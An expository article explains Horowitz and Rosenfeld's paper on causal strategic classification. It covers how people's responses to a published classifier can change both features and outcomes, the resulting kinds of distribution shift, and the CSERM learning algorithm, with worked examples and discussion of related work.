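# Horowitz and Rosenfeld's "Causal Strategic Classification: A Tale of Two Shifts" (ICML 2023)

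## What problem does the paper pose, and how do gaming and improvement differ in it?

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose subjects can respond to them. A classifier here is a rule, learned from past examples, that uses facts about a person (her features) to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether she will repay a loan. When a decision depends on the prediction, people who know the rule have a reason to change their features. Most early work assumed that these changes could affect a person's prediction but not her true outcome. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) drop that assumption in *Causal Strategic Classification* and ask how a classifier can stay accurate when some changes also affect the outcome. The problem involves two forms of distribution shift, which give the paper its subtitle, "A Tale of Two Shifts".

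The paper appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Guy Horowitz wrote a master's thesis with the same main title that year, advised by Nir Rosenfeld, according to the Technion's list of *PhD and MSc Theses*. Rosenfeld is a computer scientist at the Technion, in Israel, who works on machine learning and human behaviour.

### The standard model

The basic game comes from *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), which opens with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so it would be a useful feature for a classifier trained on past pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone can see the rule, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule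 from its decisions.

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to x', at a cost c(x, x') that both players know. Contestant picks the x' that maximises

f(x') − c(x, x').

That choice is the best response. Suppose that staying put costs nothing. A person whom the rule rejects gets −1 if she stays and 1 − c if she moves to an accepted point at cost c, so moving is worthwhile when c is less than 2. This threshold is the gap between the two labels, and it fixes the unit in which the model measures cost. A rejected person therefore moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is below 2, and a person whom the rule already accepts stays put. If cost grows with distance, those who move stop at the edge of the accepted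 region, since going further would gain them nothing.

Jury moves first and can anticipate all this. The natural remedy is to raise the acceptance threshold by as much as people can raise their scores. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that, for linear classifiers, if each unit of change in a feature takes a fixed amount of effort, the raised threshold accepts exactly the people the original would have accepted if nobody had responded.

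In the model, Jury is scored on whether its prediction from the changed features matches the true label of the *original* ones. Nothing a person does can change the correct answer, so every successful response is gaming. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, illustrates this assumption with someone who opens more credit cards without becoming more creditworthy. The assumption fits that case well, but it fits badly when a borrower pays off old debts or an applicant studies harder to get over an admission threshold.

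### When a changed feature changes the person

It can be hard to tell whether a response is gaming, like the credit cards, or improvement, like the studying. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens job applicants with a classifier that gives weight to open-source contributions, meaning code written for public projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if the two are linked only because skilled people contribute more. Either explanation could account for the link between contributions and skill in the company's past data.

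Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, find the same ambiguity in car insurance. Insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. It may be that only careful drivers enrol and the course adds nothing, or the course may make people safer. If it does make them safer, the discount still rests on a sound prediction, and the insurer also pays out on fewer accidents.

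Miller and colleagues turn the distinction into a measure. Take each person, compare the outcome she has after responding to the classifier f with the outcome she would otherwise have had, and average over the population:

I(f) = average of (outcome after responding to f − outcome without the response).

The quantity is counterfactual because both outcomes belong to the same person and only one of them ever happens. Miller and colleagues compare it to the effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment. They say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

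I(f) is an average, so gains for some people can cancel out losses for others. With outcomes coded as +1 and −1, each person who goes from negative to positive adds 2 to the sum and each who goes the other way subtracts 2, so I(f) is twice the net improvement. A classifier that improves outcomes for a tenth of the population and worsens them for another tenth scores zero, the same as one that changes nobody's outcome. The formal label "gaming" also covers classifiers that make people worse off on average. For individual responses, it is clearer to use "gaming" only for a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome, and "improvement" only for one that turns a negative outcome into a positive one.

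A classifier that relies only on features with no effect on the outcome can still lead people to improve, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose a feature X affects the outcome Y, Y affects a second feature Z, and the classifier scores people on Z alone. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z by itself, people will raise both, and their outcomes will rise with X. The incentives therefore depend on how hard each change is as well as on the causal structure. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that "gaming" and "improvement" carry moral judgments, usually made from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

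### The causal graph and the objective

Horowitz and Rosenfeld divide what matters about a person into three parts. Causal features, x_c, are visible to the classifier and affect the outcome. Correlative features, x_r, are visible and help to predict the outcome but do not affect it. The unobserved cause, u, affects the outcome but is hidden, and it is correlated with x_r. The outcome follows the rule

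y = h*(x_c, u),

where h* is a fixed function that the learner does not know. The correlative features do not appear in it. They are useful only because, before anyone responds, they carry information about u.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Rosenfeld, illustrates the same kind of graph with a loan example. Income affects whether an applicant repays. Education is only correlated with repayment, because socioeconomic status influences both. An applicant who gets a diploma to get the loan changes x_r but not her socioeconomic status.

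Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) sort the features differently in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, which also discusses lending. They give education as an example of a feature that a person can raise to improve her chance of repaying. Neither paper's example is an empirical finding, but the disagreement is a reminder that calling a feature causal is a claim about the world. The 2023 method needs to be told whether each feature is causal before it starts.

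Once the classifier is public, a person moves from x to her best response x'. Her causal features become x_c', u stays as it was, and her outcome becomes h*(x_c', u). The learner's aim is to choose the f that minimises the probability that

f(x') ≠ h*(x_c', u).

The standard model would put the old outcome y on the right-hand side. The only change to the objective is to replace y with the outcome after people respond to the classifier. The outcomes to predict therefore depend on the classifier, because each candidate prompts its own responses and those responses affect the outcomes.

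Shrivastava and colleagues also replace the old outcome with a new one, but they assume that a person who acquires new features has the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features from the start. This assumption generally fails in Horowitz and Rosenfeld's causal graph, because a person can copy someone else's x_r without acquiring the u that used to come with it.

The paper's objective rewards accuracy whether or not the outcome is good, so a bank scores as well for correctly predicting a default as for correctly predicting a repayment. Horowitz and Rosenfeld chose this deliberately, and they criticise earlier causal work for conflating the fact that outcomes can change with the wish that they change for the better. Chen and colleagues, for example, add two terms to their training objective. One penalises errors, measured against the original outcome, when people alter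 only features that do not affect the outcome. The other rewards the classifier for accepting people who alter features that do affect it. The objective therefore encourages changes in outcomes but does not measure whether the classifier predicts the new outcomes correctly.

The complaint goes too far as a description of all the earlier literature. Shavit and colleagues had already defined accurate prediction and better outcomes as separate goals, and had shown that a single decision rule may not achieve both. But their results concern linear regression, where the decision is a score on a continuous scale, and their decision-maker learns by publishing a series of rules and watching what people do. Podimata describes the 2023 paper as the extension to classification, with the decision-maker's accuracy as its goal.

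The separation matters because outcomes can also get worse. For example, *Motivational spillovers from awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016), a field study of incentives but not of a learned classifier, examined an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants. Workers with a history of lateness became more punctual, but some timed their behaviour to the award's eligibility rules. Workers whose attendance had been above average before the award became 8% less efficient at daily laundry tasks. The researchers attributed this to a sense of unfairness among people whose good attendance had previously gone unrewarded. Best-response models can't represent that mechanism, so the study supports only the general point that incentives can lower what they are meant to raise, not any particular form of h*.

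### One person under different rules

Suppose, in an invented example, that there is one causal feature, x_c, and one correlative feature, x_r, and that x_r initially equals u for everybody. The true outcome is positive when x_c + u is at least 2. Changing features costs half the squared distance moved. One applicant has x_c = 1 and x_r = u = 0.5, so x_c + u is 1.5 and her true outcome is negative.

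On data collected before anyone responds, the rule "accept if x_c + x_r is at least 2" never errs, because x_r equals u and the true label is positive exactly when x_c + u is at least 2. Once the rule is public, a user whose features sum to 1.5 takes the shortest path to the boundary by raising each feature by 0.25, and the rule accepts her. But raising x_r does not change u, so x_c + u is only 1.75 and the prediction is wrong.

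If the threshold rises to 3, the shortest path takes her to (1.75, 1.25), at a cost of 0.5625, well under her limit of 2. This time x_c + u reaches 2.25, so her outcome turns positive and the acceptance is correct. Half of the cost comes from changing x_r, which does nothing for her outcome. She changes it anyway because reaching the boundary through x_c alone would cost twice as much.

Under a third rule, "accept if x_r is at least 1.5", she raises x_r by 1 and leaves x_c alone. That is pure gaming.

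| Rule | She moves to (x_c, x_r) | Cost | x_c + u afterwards | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_c + x_r at least 2 | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.0625 | 1.75 | +1 | −1 |
| x_c + x_r at least 3 | (1.75, 1.25) | 0.5625 | 2.25 | +1 | +1 |
| x_r at least 1.5 | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 |

The standard model would count all three acceptances as errors because the applicant's original outcome was negative, while the 2023 objective counts the second as correct. She slightly prefers the third rule to the second because it gets her accepted at a lower cost, and in this model she cares only about the prediction and the cost.

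The threshold of 3 does not help everyone. Someone who starts at x_c = 0.3 and x_r = u = 0.5 will move to (1.4, 1.6) at a cost of 1.21. Her x_c + u is then 1.9, just short of what a positive outcome requires. Although she has really changed a causal feature, her response still counts as gaming because her outcome did not change.

Under a different h*, raising a causal feature can be harmful. Suppose the outcome is positive only when x_c + u lies between 2 and 3, as with a training load that helps an athlete up to a point and then injures her. A person with x_c = 2 and u = 0.5 starts at 2.5, so her outcome is positive. Under the rule "accept if x_c is at least 3", she raises x_c by 1 at a cost of 0.5, which brings her to 3.5 and makes her outcome negative. In the standard model, her acceptance would still count as correct.

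## Why does letting outcomes change produce two kinds of distribution shift?

A classifier trained on past examples works on new people only to the extent that they resemble those examples. When people respond to the classifier, they can change the mix of features in the population, written p(x), and the chance of each outcome among people with given features, written p(y | x). Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone, while full distribution shift is a change in both. *Causal Strategic Classification* shows, counterintuitively, that p(y | x) changes when people's features move but their outcomes stay fixed, and can stay the same when their outcomes change along with their features.

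In an invented example, a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Half of the population is at 0, 30% at 1 and 20% at 2, and the chances of a positive outcome at those values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The classifier accepts only people at 2. The cost of changing the feature is the squared distance moved. People at 1 can reach 2 at a cost of 1, which is below the limit of 2, so they all move. People at 0 stay because their cost would be 4. If nobody moved, the classifier would be right about 90% of the people at 0, 60% of those at 1 and 90% of those at 2, for an overall accuracy of 0.81.

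### When the feature is only correlative

Suppose first that the feature has no effect on the outcome. The people who move from 1 to 2 keep their outcomes. Half of the population is now at 2, where the average chance of a positive outcome is (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.6. Accuracy falls to 0.75.

Lemma 1 of the paper is the general form of this calculation. For features with finitely many values (the paper writes integrals), it reads

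p^f(x_r') = Σ p(x_r)

p^f(y | x_r') = Σ [p(x_r) / p^f(x_r')] · p(y | x_r).

The superscript f marks the distribution after people respond to f. Both sums run over every starting point x_r from which people end up at x_r'. The ratio in the second line is the share of the people now at x_r' who came from x_r. In the example, 60% of the people at 2 came from 1 and 40% were there already.

After the move, the classifier cannot distinguish the two groups. Collecting more data on people at 2 would improve the estimate of the 0.6, but it would not show which of them are the 40% with negative outcomes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld call this informational uncertainty, as opposed to statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate.

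Everything on the right-hand side of Lemma 1 comes from the clean distribution, so a learner who knows that distribution and the cost of changing features can work out the consequences of any rule before publishing it. The clean distribution is therefore enough to construct the best possible classifier (the paper's Corollary 1). Suppose the scale in the example also has a value 3 that nobody starts with. The best rule then accepts only people at 3. Those at 2 move up, those at 1 don't because the cost is too high, and accuracy returns to 0.81.

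Standard strategic classification already has all of this, since the problem is exactly the standard one when a classifier uses only correlative features. The causal model adds the other kind of shift.

### When the feature is causal

Now suppose the feature does affect the outcome, and the hidden cause u has the same distribution among people at 0, 1 and 2. Someone who moves from 1 to 2 then has the same chance of a positive outcome as the people who started at 2. The chance at 2 stays at 0.9, and accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90.

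| | Share of people at 2 | Chance of a positive outcome at 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| People at 1 move, feature correlative | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| People at 1 move, feature causal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Lemma 2 covers classifiers that use only causal features, on the assumption that x_c and u are independent. The chance of an outcome is then

p^f(y' | x_c') = Σ p(u), over every u for which h*(x_c', u) = y'.

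The classifier f does not appear on the right-hand side. The probability of an outcome at x_c' is the same sum before anyone responds, because h* is a fixed rule and u has the same distribution everywhere. The probability is therefore the same for people who started at x_c' and people who moved there. Only the distribution of features shifts, so learning reduces to learning under covariate shift (Corollary 2).

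Covariate shift alone can still reduce accuracy substantially. Suppose the causal feature is the same, but a more lenient rule accepts people at 1 or 2. If nobody moved, its accuracy would be 0.75. But people at 0 will move to 1, at a cost of 1, and the chance of a positive outcome there is only 0.4. The rule then accepts everyone, and its accuracy drops to 0.50, even though p(y | x) has not changed.

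A causal feature also makes outcomes harder for the learner to predict. Under the rule that accepts only people at 3, the chance at 3 would be 0.9 if the feature were correlative, because the people who move there keep their old outcomes. If the feature is causal, the chance depends on the value of h* at 3. The clean data contain nobody at 3, so the learner can't tell from them whether more of the feature would help further or do harm. Data on people who have moved to 3 would reduce this statistical uncertainty.

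### When the classifier uses everything

Most classifiers would use both kinds of feature, and u is not independent of the correlative ones. Lemma 3 handles this general case by adding one factor to the sum:

p^f(y' | x') = Σ ν_f(u; x') · p(u), over every u for which h*(x_c', u) = y'

ν_f(u; x') = Σ p(x | u) / p^f(x'), over every x from which people end up at x'.

The factor ν_f compares how common a hidden cause u is among the people who end up at x' with how common it is in the whole population. A value of 2 means that u is twice as common at x'. If x and u are independent, p(x | u) equals p(x), so the sum in the numerator equals p^f(x') and the factor is 1 for every u. Lemma 3 then reduces to Lemma 2.

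The shift in p(y | x) is the difference between ν_f with responses and ν_f without them. Horowitz and Rosenfeld describe ν_f itself as measuring how far f pushes the problem away from covariate shift, with values near one meaning that covariate shift approximately holds, but ν_f can differ from one even when nobody moves. In the correlative version of the example, suppose that u alone decides the outcome. A favourable u occurs in 35% of the population and in 90% of the people who start at 2, so ν_f at 2 is 0.9 / 0.35, or about 2.6, before any response. After people at 1 move, it is 0.6 / 0.35, or about 1.7, which is closer to one even though p(y | x) has changed.

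The paper derives a trade-off from its three lemmas. Correlative features expose the classifier to full distribution shift, but clean data are enough to handle it. Causal features bring the problem closer to covariate shift, a simpler case, but people may change their features to values for which the learner has seen few outcomes. The training method therefore combines a model of the clean distribution with data gathered after people respond.

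### The shifts do not match gaming and improvement

By the paper's lemmas, pure gaming through correlative features changes both p(x) and p(y | x), while a response through causal features that are independent of u changes only p(x). *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reverses this when it summarises the 2023 paper as showing that gaming changes only p(x) while improvement also changes p(y | x). The mistake is understandable, since improvement does change individual outcomes. But p(y | x) describes everyone who has the features x, and it stays the same if the people who move to x have the same distribution of outcomes as those already there.

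Even the corrected pairing doesn't always hold. In the causal version of the example, a tenth of the people who moved from 1 to 2 still have negative outcomes. If raising the feature never worsens an outcome, theirs were already negative before they moved, so their responses count as gaming even though the shift is purely a covariate shift.

The reverse also happens in an example from König and colleagues, who study recourse, which is advice to rejected applicants on what to change. Half of the applicants for a software job have a master's degree, and each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but applicants without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The classifier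 rejects people with no activity, who are exactly the unqualified applicants without a degree.

Suppose that they all respond by earning a degree, which is a causal feature. Their autonomy is at most 0.55, so only those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. That is about 18% of the group, compared with 55% of people who had the degree from the start. The chance of being qualified given a degree and GitHub activity therefore falls, which makes this a full distribution shift even though nobody gamed a correlative feature. The chance falls because a correlative feature determined who had to earn a degree, and so selected people with a low u. König and colleagues calculate that if post-response applicants make up just 20% of the data for the next model, it will reject everyone with that profile, including people who held the degree all along.

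### Should a classifier use only causal features?

Dropping correlative features looks attractive if they bring full distribution shift. Góis and colleagues prove two theorems that support dropping them, under different assumptions.

The first result concerns outcomes that x_c and u determine completely. The ambiguous region is the set of x_c values at which the outcome depends on u. Góis and colleagues assume that a change of limited size can take anyone from this region to a point where the outcome is positive whatever u is. They also assume that the outcome score varies continuously with x_c, that each causal feature has one favourable direction for everybody, and that the cost of a change is its distance. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 4.6 states that some classifier using only causal features makes no errors, provided that people are willing to spend enough to be accepted. That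 classifier still makes no errors if they become willing to spend more.

The classifier achieves this by accepting only points where the outcome is positive for every u. People who already meet that standard have positive outcomes. Those in the ambiguous region move to the boundary, and their outcomes become positive too. Everyone else starts with a negative outcome and either stays put and is correctly rejected, or moves to the boundary, where their outcome becomes positive.

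In one of their worked examples, u is 0 or 1 with equal chance, x_c is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive when x_c + 0.5u is at least 0. The ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0, and the demanding rule accepts people with x_c of at least 0. This rule wrongly rejects one person in eight if nobody moves, but makes no errors if people will spend at least 0.5 to be accepted. Góis and colleagues find that it is the best linear rule even when people will spend only 1/3, which is less than the theorem requires. For budgets from 0.2 up to 1/3, a rule that also uses the correlative feature does better.

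The paper's simulations follow the same pattern. Horowitz and Rosenfeld searched over the weights of linear classifiers on data with one causal and one correlative feature, and the best weight on the correlative feature shrank to zero as people became willing to put more effort into changing their features. Classifiers that used the correlative feature also did badly when people were willing to put in more effort at test time than in training. The pattern held in a second experiment with real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, though the hidden cause and the repayments were synthetic. Age served as the correlative feature that applicants could alter, which is an odd choice because applicants can misreport their age but not change it.

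Zero error requires strong assumptions. If u is unbounded, as with a normally distributed variable in a linear model, no value of x_c is high enough to guarantee a positive outcome. Requiring a single favourable direction also excludes cases like the athlete's training load.

The second theorem does not assume a bounded ambiguous region. Outcomes are now random given x_c and u, and the institution trains on clean data without anticipating responses. Góis and colleagues measure its performance with cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability the model gives the true outcome approaches zero. After people respond, the loss has three parts. The first is the randomness that would remain even if u were known. The second, the incomplete-information error, comes from not observing u. The third, the transfer error, arises when the best model for the clean data is no longer the best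 for the new data.

A classifier restricted to causal features has zero transfer error, because p(y | x_c) does not change. This follows from Lemma 2, which requires x_c and u to be independent, and the graph in the 2026 paper has no link between them. The result also requires a training procedure that finds the best causal model. Under Theorem 5.2, the total loss is then at most H(U) + H(Y | X), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the hidden cause has two possible values, H(U) is at most one bit. Dropping the correlative features loses the information they carried about u. The resulting incomplete-information error equals I(Y; U | X_c), which measures how much knowing u would improve a prediction from x_c.

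No such limit exists for classifiers that also use correlative features, since people can change those features until they predict something quite different. The limit is missing only in the worst case and only for cross-entropy, since an error rate can never exceed 100%. How much worse a classifier does in practice depends on which features people find easy to change. When Góis and colleagues made the correlative feature much easier to change than the causal one, the classifier that used both did far worse than the one that used only the causal feature. When they made the causal feature much easier to change instead, the classifier that used both did slightly better.

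Outside strategic settings, there is less support for using only causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models across domains (different populations or settings) and found that models using all available features were more accurate than causal models in every task, in both the original domains and new ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers an explanation: the non-causal features in those tasks stayed reliable across domains, while the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome changed. That stability is hard to count on when a classifier rewards people for changing a feature, so the result provides little evidence about features that are easy to manipulate, but it is a good reason to keep the other non-causal features.

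Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, turn this into a rule for choosing features. They start with the causes of the outcome and add informative non-causal features that people cannot manipulate, directly or indirectly, to form a set they call the stable blanket. For two common kinds of objective, they prove that a predictor based on this set is never worse for the institution than one based on the causes alone. The first is an adversary's aim of maximising the institution's error. The second is the usual objective in strategic classification, but with a score as the prediction instead of a yes-or-no decision. For other objectives, the predictor based on the causes alone can be better.

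Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical tunnel with a controllable light source and several sensors. One player predicted a binary quantity derived from the first sensor, and the other could interfere with the third sensor to lower the predictions. Using every reading gave the worst predictions when the interference could be large. Using the light settings and the second sensor, which nobody could interfere with, gave lower error than using the light settings alone. They would have left out the second sensor if they had trusted the causal graph they first drew from the tunnel's documentation. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, probably because of a hidden influence such as background light.

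When the causal structure is uncertain, a few labelled examples from the new population can help choose between sets of features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for linear regression, the number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the gap in error between the best set and the others. Large shifts tend to widen that gap, so causal knowledge helps most when shifts are large. This result assumes a fixed target population. In strategic classification, each new classifier produces a new population, so examples collected under one classifier may not be enough to choose the features for the next.

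## How does the learning algorithm work, and what must it know in advance?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the classifier f that makes the fewest errors on past data. Strategic ERM (SERM) moves each person to her best response but keeps her old outcome. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method, CSERM, also updates the outcome. The new outcome, h*(x_c', u), depends on an unknown rule h* and an unobserved cause u, so CSERM learns both f and h, an estimate of the outcome rule. The learner publishes f, observes people's responses and their outcomes, improves h and retrains f.

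### Predicting the new outcome

The learner first trains h on clean data to predict the outcome from causal features x_c and correlative features x_r, using x_r as a proxy for u. It then evaluates h at each person's new causal features and *old* correlative features, (x_c', x_r). The old correlative features are a better guide to u than the new ones, because u has not changed.

The earlier applicant has x_c = 1 and x_r = u = 0.5, and her outcome is positive if x_c + u is at least 2. Under the rule "accept if x_c + x_r is at least 2", she moves to (1.25, 0.75). An accurate h correctly predicts a negative outcome from her new x_c and old x_r, (1.25, 0.5), but would wrongly predict a positive one if both features were new.

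Using x_r in place of u works perfectly here because x_r equals u in the clean data. If x_r is less informative about u, the method must also assume that, among people with the same x_r, the distribution of u doesn't depend on x_c. For example, among borrowers with the same education, those with higher incomes may also tend to have richer families who help with repayments. In that case, h's estimate of the effect of income will include some of the effect of family help, so h will overestimate how much a raise would improve repayment. The paper's model allows x_c and u to be dependent, so this bias can arise within it.

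People who stay put keep their old outcomes, and using h for them could only add errors. CSERM therefore trains f on a "soft" label,

ỹ = y + μ · (h(x_c', x_r) − y),

where μ is close to 0 for someone who will stay and close to 1 for someone who will move. A hard switch between the two labels would make it difficult to improve f by small steps. Instead, μ is the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises from zero as the cost of moving rises from zero, and the other falls towards zero as the cost passes 2, the most that anyone will pay.

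The approximation is rough for low-cost moves. If the paper's "temperature" parameter multiplies the cost, the value of 4 used in the experiments on real data gives μ = 0.81 for a move with cost 0.5625, but only 0.12 for one with cost 0.0625. The algorithm therefore treats someone who moves a very short distance almost as if she had stayed, even if the move changes her outcome.

### Training the classifier

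The number of errors usually stays the same when f changes slightly, so it gives no direction for improvement. For linear classifiers, a common substitute is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}, where w holds the weights on the features and b is a constant. The loss is zero when the score w·x + b has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Otherwise, it increases linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction.

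Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, show why putting people's new features into this formula works badly. People who move stop exactly on the boundary, where the score is 0 and the loss is 1. Their loss is the same whether they moved almost as far as they were willing to or hardly at all, and whether their outcomes are positive or negative.

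Their "strategic hinge" uses the original features and adds the furthest distance that people are willing to move:

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)}.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and 2 is the furthest anyone will move if cost equals distance. If cost is α times the squared distance, the limit is √(2/α), which is also 2 in the example, where α is one half. The inner bracket is positive for people f will accept after they respond and negative for people it will reject.

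Under the rule "accept if x_c + x_r is at least 3", the applicant's score is −1.5 and the bracket is −1.5 + 2√2, or about 1.33, so she will be accepted. SERM uses her old outcome of −1, which gives a loss of 2.33 and favors a stricter f. If h correctly predicts that her outcome will become positive, CSERM's soft label is 0.61 and the loss is 0.19.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested both versions of the hinge on synthetic data with fixed outcomes. On the easier problems, the naive version reached roughly the same accuracy but needed more examples. On a harder one, it never reached the best accuracy. They also proved a bound on the strategic hinge's errors on new data, assuming that labels do not depend on the classifier. The bound does not automatically extend to CSERM, because CSERM's soft labels depend on the classifier.

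### Learning from people's responses

After publishing f, the learner collects dirty data, adds them to the earlier data and retrains h on everything. It then retrains f on the clean data, because it can predict where people will move only if it knows where they start. In the experiments, the learner repeated this for ten rounds, then kept the version of f that did best on a separate validation set.

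The rounds follow the framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) for models that change the data they will later face. The simplest strategy, repeated risk minimisation, fits each new model to the data that the last one produced. If the process settles, the result is a stable model, meaning that no other model does better on the data this one produces.

A stable model is not always the best one, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A feature X is 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The prediction affects the coin. With one choice of numbers, the real chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. Retraining settles at the stable model, θ = 0.25, where the predictions match the real chances exactly. But θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error, because predictions further from 1/2 make the coin more predictable. CSERM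 aims for this lower-error kind of solution by estimating how people and outcomes will respond to each candidate f before the learner publishes it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data do not respond too sharply to changes in the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. The strategic hinge is not convex when the label is positive, so the theorem would not cover CSERM even if CSERM were plain retraining.

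Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Their result is about the published model, whereas CSERM pools past data to train h. This makes sense because the true outcome rule is the same in every round. Horowitz and Rosenfeld do not prove that CSERM converges.

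### Repairing the dirty data

Training on dirty data can make h predict wrongly. The learner sees a person's new features and new outcome, but the outcome depends on u, and her altered x_r is no longer a reliable guide to u. The applicant who moved to (1.25, 0.75) has a negative outcome, while people who were there from the start have positive ones. Training on her uncorrected record would make h underrate that combination of features.

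The learner therefore estimates her original x_r. It is given the published rule and the costs, so it can compute every starting point that would have led someone to where she ended up. It then averages the x_r values of those points, weighted by how common each point was in the clean data. It estimates how common they were with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump of probability around each clean example and adds up the bumps.

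Suppose the rule is "accept if x_c + x_r is at least 3" and the learner sees someone at (1.75, 1.25). For simplicity, consider only three possible starting points.

| Possible start (x_c, x_r) | Weight in the clean data |
|---|---|
| (1.75, 1.25), without moving | 0.1 |
| (1.25, 0.75) | 0.3 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.1 |

The estimate is (0.1 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.75. The learner replaces 1.25 with 0.75, keeps x_c at 1.75 and adds the repaired record to h's training data. In the model, people who are not on the boundary have not moved, so their records need no repair.

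The repair corrects x_r on average but cannot recover any one person's starting point. Everyone who ends up at the same place gets the same estimate, even if their outcomes differ. A person's outcome contains some information about u, and so about her original x_r, but the repair does not use it. Using it would require an estimate of the outcome rule, which h is still learning.

### Steering people towards unfamiliar features

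Dirty data improve h only in the places that people move to, and f determines where those are. If f keeps sending people to familiar places, h may never learn that a better classifier exists. CSERM therefore adds an exploration term to the training objective for f:

λ · average of log q̂(x_c', x_r).

Here q̂ is the learner's estimate of the density of all the data collected so far, and the learner updates this estimate each round. Training minimises the objective, so the term favours classifiers that lead people to feature combinations with low estimated density. The term uses the density at (x_c', x_r) because the learner evaluates h there.

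The weight λ shrinks over time. In the experiments on real data, it fell to 40% of its previous value each round, so the learner gave up some expected accuracy in early rounds to gather information, then used that information in later ones. Exploration also burdens the people being judged, who may put effort into changes whose effect on their outcomes nobody yet knows.

### What the learner must know about responses

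Both the predictions and the repair depend on knowing how people respond to the rule. Horowitz and Rosenfeld assume that everyone knows the rule, chooses exactly the best response and faces the same known costs. Someone who moved further past the boundary than she needed to would look like a person who had never moved, so the algorithm would not repair her record.

The form of the cost function affects which features people change. With squared-distance costs, people respond to the rule x_c + x_r by raising both features equally. Shrivastava and colleagues assume a fixed cost per unit for each feature, so people change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. If x_r cost slightly less to change than x_c, everyone who responded to this rule would change only x_r, and every response would be gaming.

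The appendix of *Causal Strategic Classification* allows a general quadratic cost, dᵀQd for a change d, but mistakenly states that people move perpendicular to the boundary. This is correct for the experiments, where the cost was a multiple of the squared distance. For a general Q, the lowest-cost direction is Q⁻¹w, where w is the vector perpendicular to the boundary.

Suppose that changing x_r costs four times as much as changing x_c and that f weights them equally. Raising the score by 1 costs 0.8 if a person raises x_c by 0.8 and x_r by 0.2, but 1.25 if she raises each by 0.5. Tracing people back at right angles to f's decision boundary would therefore give the wrong starting points and underestimate how far people can raise their scores, with a limit of 1.26 instead of 1.58.

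*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) takes a more cautious approach to standard strategic classification when costs are uncertain. The learner specifies a set of plausible costs and looks for the classifier with the best worst-case performance across that set.

CSERM also needs clean data, and a lender that has published its criteria for years may not have it. The density estimate becomes less reliable as the number of features grows, and the experiments on real data used at most 12 visible features.

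### What if the feature labels are wrong?

The learner must also be told which features are causal and which are correlative. To test how much mistakes matter, Horowitz and Rosenfeld mislabeled random subsets of features and, for comparison, discarded the same subsets instead. CSERM's accuracy fell slowly as more features were mislabeled and much faster as more were discarded. With every feature mislabeled, its accuracy fell to SERM's level on the card-fraud data but stayed above SERM's on the spam data.

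This suggests that a learner who is unsure of a feature's type should guess the type and keep the feature. But the researchers mislabeled features at random, while an institution's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, such as treating every credential as causal.

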